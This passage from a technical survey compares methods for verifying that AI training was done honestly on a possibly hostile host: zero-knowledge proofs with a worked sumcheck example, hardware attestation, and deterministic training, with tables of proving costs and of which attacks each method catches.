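A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. It requires no second provider, enclave or trusted auditor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The trainer first rewrites training as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime, then commits to the data, the weights and all intermediate values, and finally answers random challenges that it could not answer consistently if an equation were false.

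One common technique, the sumcheck protocol, lets the trainer prove the total of a long sum without the verifier having to add it up. For example, suppose the trainer claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 add up to 11 over the four combinations where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The trainer sends the sum over y as a function of x, which is 7x + 2. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 and gets 2 + 9 = 11, as claimed.
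2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, where the function gives 30. The trainer now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 30.
3. The trainer sends g(4, y) = 12y + 9. Substituting 0 and 1 gives 9 + 21 = 30.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, where this function gives 69, and computes g(4, 5) directly. It is also 69, so the proof succeeds.

A trainer who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different function in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a check at a random x would almost certainly expose the lie. A sum of a million terms takes 20 such rounds. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. For functions that are hard to write as sums and products, the trainer proves that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table.

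*zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first such system for deep learning. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves training steps of a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11. Arun and colleagues report that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 882 seconds, but Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes. At 882 seconds per step, proving 273,000 steps would take 7.6 years.

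Newer systems can prove the training of much larger models, mostly fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Every operation in a training step | 10 million parameters | About 15 or 22 minutes per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each LoRA step, and the choice of data | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
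| VeriLoRA | Each LoRA step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's result on inputs the auditor chooses | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 53 seconds for the smallest model, 131 for the largest |

According to Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps themselves. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would need 34 to 69 hours of proving, which may be acceptable for a valuable model. At that rate, proving a pretraining run would take far too long. Proving is slow partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. One step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only because the program processes the layers one at a time. The arithmetic also uses much larger whole numbers than AI chips are designed to handle.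 Checking a proof takes only milliseconds to seconds.

The proof in *zkLLMPoT* shows only that the committed model reaches a claimed score on the auditor's inputs, so it takes the same time however long training lasted. A model with a backdoor can also reach that score.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that save time by proving only randomly sampled iterations. The cryptography is much stronger than a log, but the chance of catching a few false steps is still 1 − (1 − q)^m.

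A proof of every training step covers the schedule, data order and memory faults, because the equations specify the state from which each step must start. The proof does not cover anything the equations do not specify, so the equations should also require random numbers to be derived from an agreed seed.

### Attesting the properties of a model

Ordinary attestation lets a customer check which code an enclave loaded. It does not connect a particular model file to that code or show what data the code read. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) makes this connection for language models, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

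The software hashes the inputs of an operation, runs it, and hashes the outputs. It adds the GPU's attestation, and the hardware signs the whole set. For example, the signed report can record that fine-tuning one model on a dataset produced another model, with each of the three identified by its hash, or that a model achieved a certain score on a benchmark. A regulator can check the report later without seeing the data or the weights. Inside the protected machine, these measurements added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

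A large training set doesn't fit in protected memory, so the program reads examples in random order from a disk that the host controls. The program hashes each example as it uses it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. In a simplified version that adds the hashes modulo 16, three examples with hashes 5, 9 and 4 give 2 in any order. If the host delivers the first example twice and withholds the second, the sum is 14 instead, which exposes the replacement.

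For the same reason, the combined hash does not show the order in which the program read the examples. Unless the attested code shuffles the examples itself, a harmful order produces the same report as an untampered one. The report also cannot show hostile scheduling of an asynchronous program, because the code, inputs and outputs are all recorded correctly. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side-channel leakage.

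### Deterministic training

Deterministic training, in which the data, code and seed fully determine the model, prevents all the scheduling attacks and makes restarts with the same seed useless to the host. The host can still change the data order, the random numbers or the weights, but anyone who repeats the training step can detect the change.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company that also developed Verde, carried out a very large training run of this kind. They trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens, in 80,957 steps on 48 H100 GPUs. An improved version of RepOps gives the same bits on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors. The starting weights come from Philox, the counter-based generator described earlier, and the data order does not change with the number of machines. The GPUs add their gradients in a fixed order.

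Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each restart, the developers compared the hashes of repeated steps with the original hashes to confirm that training had resumed correctly. A customer could use the same comparison to guard against a host that crashes a run in order to get a different outcome.

Volunteers can each repeat a few steps on one machine, because the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps are public. At the measured speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and 2.4 years to repeat the whole run, so the protection depends on how many steps people check. The RepOps library is also proprietary, and auditors who use it would reproduce any fault in it.

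Exact reproducibility across machines still slows training considerably.

| Method | Training | Time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Logged rounding | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 | 1.2–1.4 times |
| RepOps (2025), 32-bit | Llama-1B on an A100 | 1.7 times |
| RepOps (2025), 32-bit | Llama-1B on a T4, an older GPU | 4.7 times |
| OPEN-1B, 8-bit, without hashes | 48 H100s | 5.2 times |
| OPEN-1B, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 48 H100s | 6.7 times |
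| OPEN-1B, 16-bit, without hashes | 48 H100s | 8.8 times |

Donaghy and colleagues summarise the slowdown as about fivefold, but that figure excludes the time the real run spent computing hashes at every step. They expect that moving the hashing to the GPU would remove nearly all of that time. The slowdown is larger than in the 2025 tests, probably because the baseline is now highly optimised 16-bit training instead of 32-bit training. Their 8-bit model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit comparison run, but the number format is a more likely cause than determinism. *CertiSum* (2026) aims for bitwise-identical training in a 4-bit format.

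A customer who can check the run on the same model of GPU may need only a framework's ordinary deterministic mode. Vaswani and colleagues' design for Graphcore's processor is another exception, because that chip's compiler fixes the schedule.

All of these systems fix a synchronous order of steps. Cyclades, the deterministic form of asynchronous SGD mentioned earlier, instead keeps the threads from interfering with one another. Before a round of updates, it finds which examples share weights and groups them together. Suppose example A uses weights 1 and 2, B uses 2 and 3, C uses 7 and 8, and D uses 9. A and B share weight 2, so one thread has to process them in order. Other threads can process C and D at any time, because no other example uses their weights. The host can therefore pause any thread without changing the result.

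Sparse data give many separate groups of examples, as in a recommendation system where each example concerns one user and a few products. But in an ordinary neural network, the examples share nearly all the weights, so they form one group that a single thread has to process.

### Which methods cover which attacks

The table compares the methods under a hostile host. Most entries are inferred from the methods' designs, because published tests mainly cover false gradients and altered data or weights.

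| Method | Schedule | Data order | Random numbers | Memory and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled recomputation in an enclave, as in *GOAT* | Blocked, because the enclave applies the steps in order | Blocked, because the enclave draws the minibatches | Blocked if the host cannot influence the enclave's seed | Likely to catch frequent GPU errors but miss a few; trusts the enclave's memory |
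| Dispute between providers, as in *Verde* | Exposed if one provider is honest | Exposed if the order was agreed | Exposed if the seed was agreed | Exposed unless every provider has the same fault |
| Proof-of-learning | Stale updates may pass | Exposed only if the verifier compares the log with an agreed order | Exposed only if the verifier recomputes the numbers from an agreed seed | May miss changes within the tolerance or in unchecked intervals |
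| *Training Witnesses*, with the recorder in an enclave | Exposed in sampled steps | Exposed if the order was agreed | Exposed in sampled steps if the seed was agreed | Exposed between steps; within a step, only if sampled |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Exposed | Exposed if the proof includes the agreed order | Exposed if the proof includes the agreed seed | Exposed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the result only | Exposed only if the score falls | Exposed only if the score falls | Exposed only if the score falls | Exposed only if the score falls |
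| Property attestation, as in *PAL\*M* | Not covered if the program is asynchronous | Repeated or missing examples exposed, order not recorded | Depends on the attested code and its source of randomness | Depends on the hardware |
| Deterministic training in an enclave | Blocked | Blocked if the enclave shuffles the data | Blocked if the seed was agreed | Depends on the hardware, but a repeat run would expose a change |
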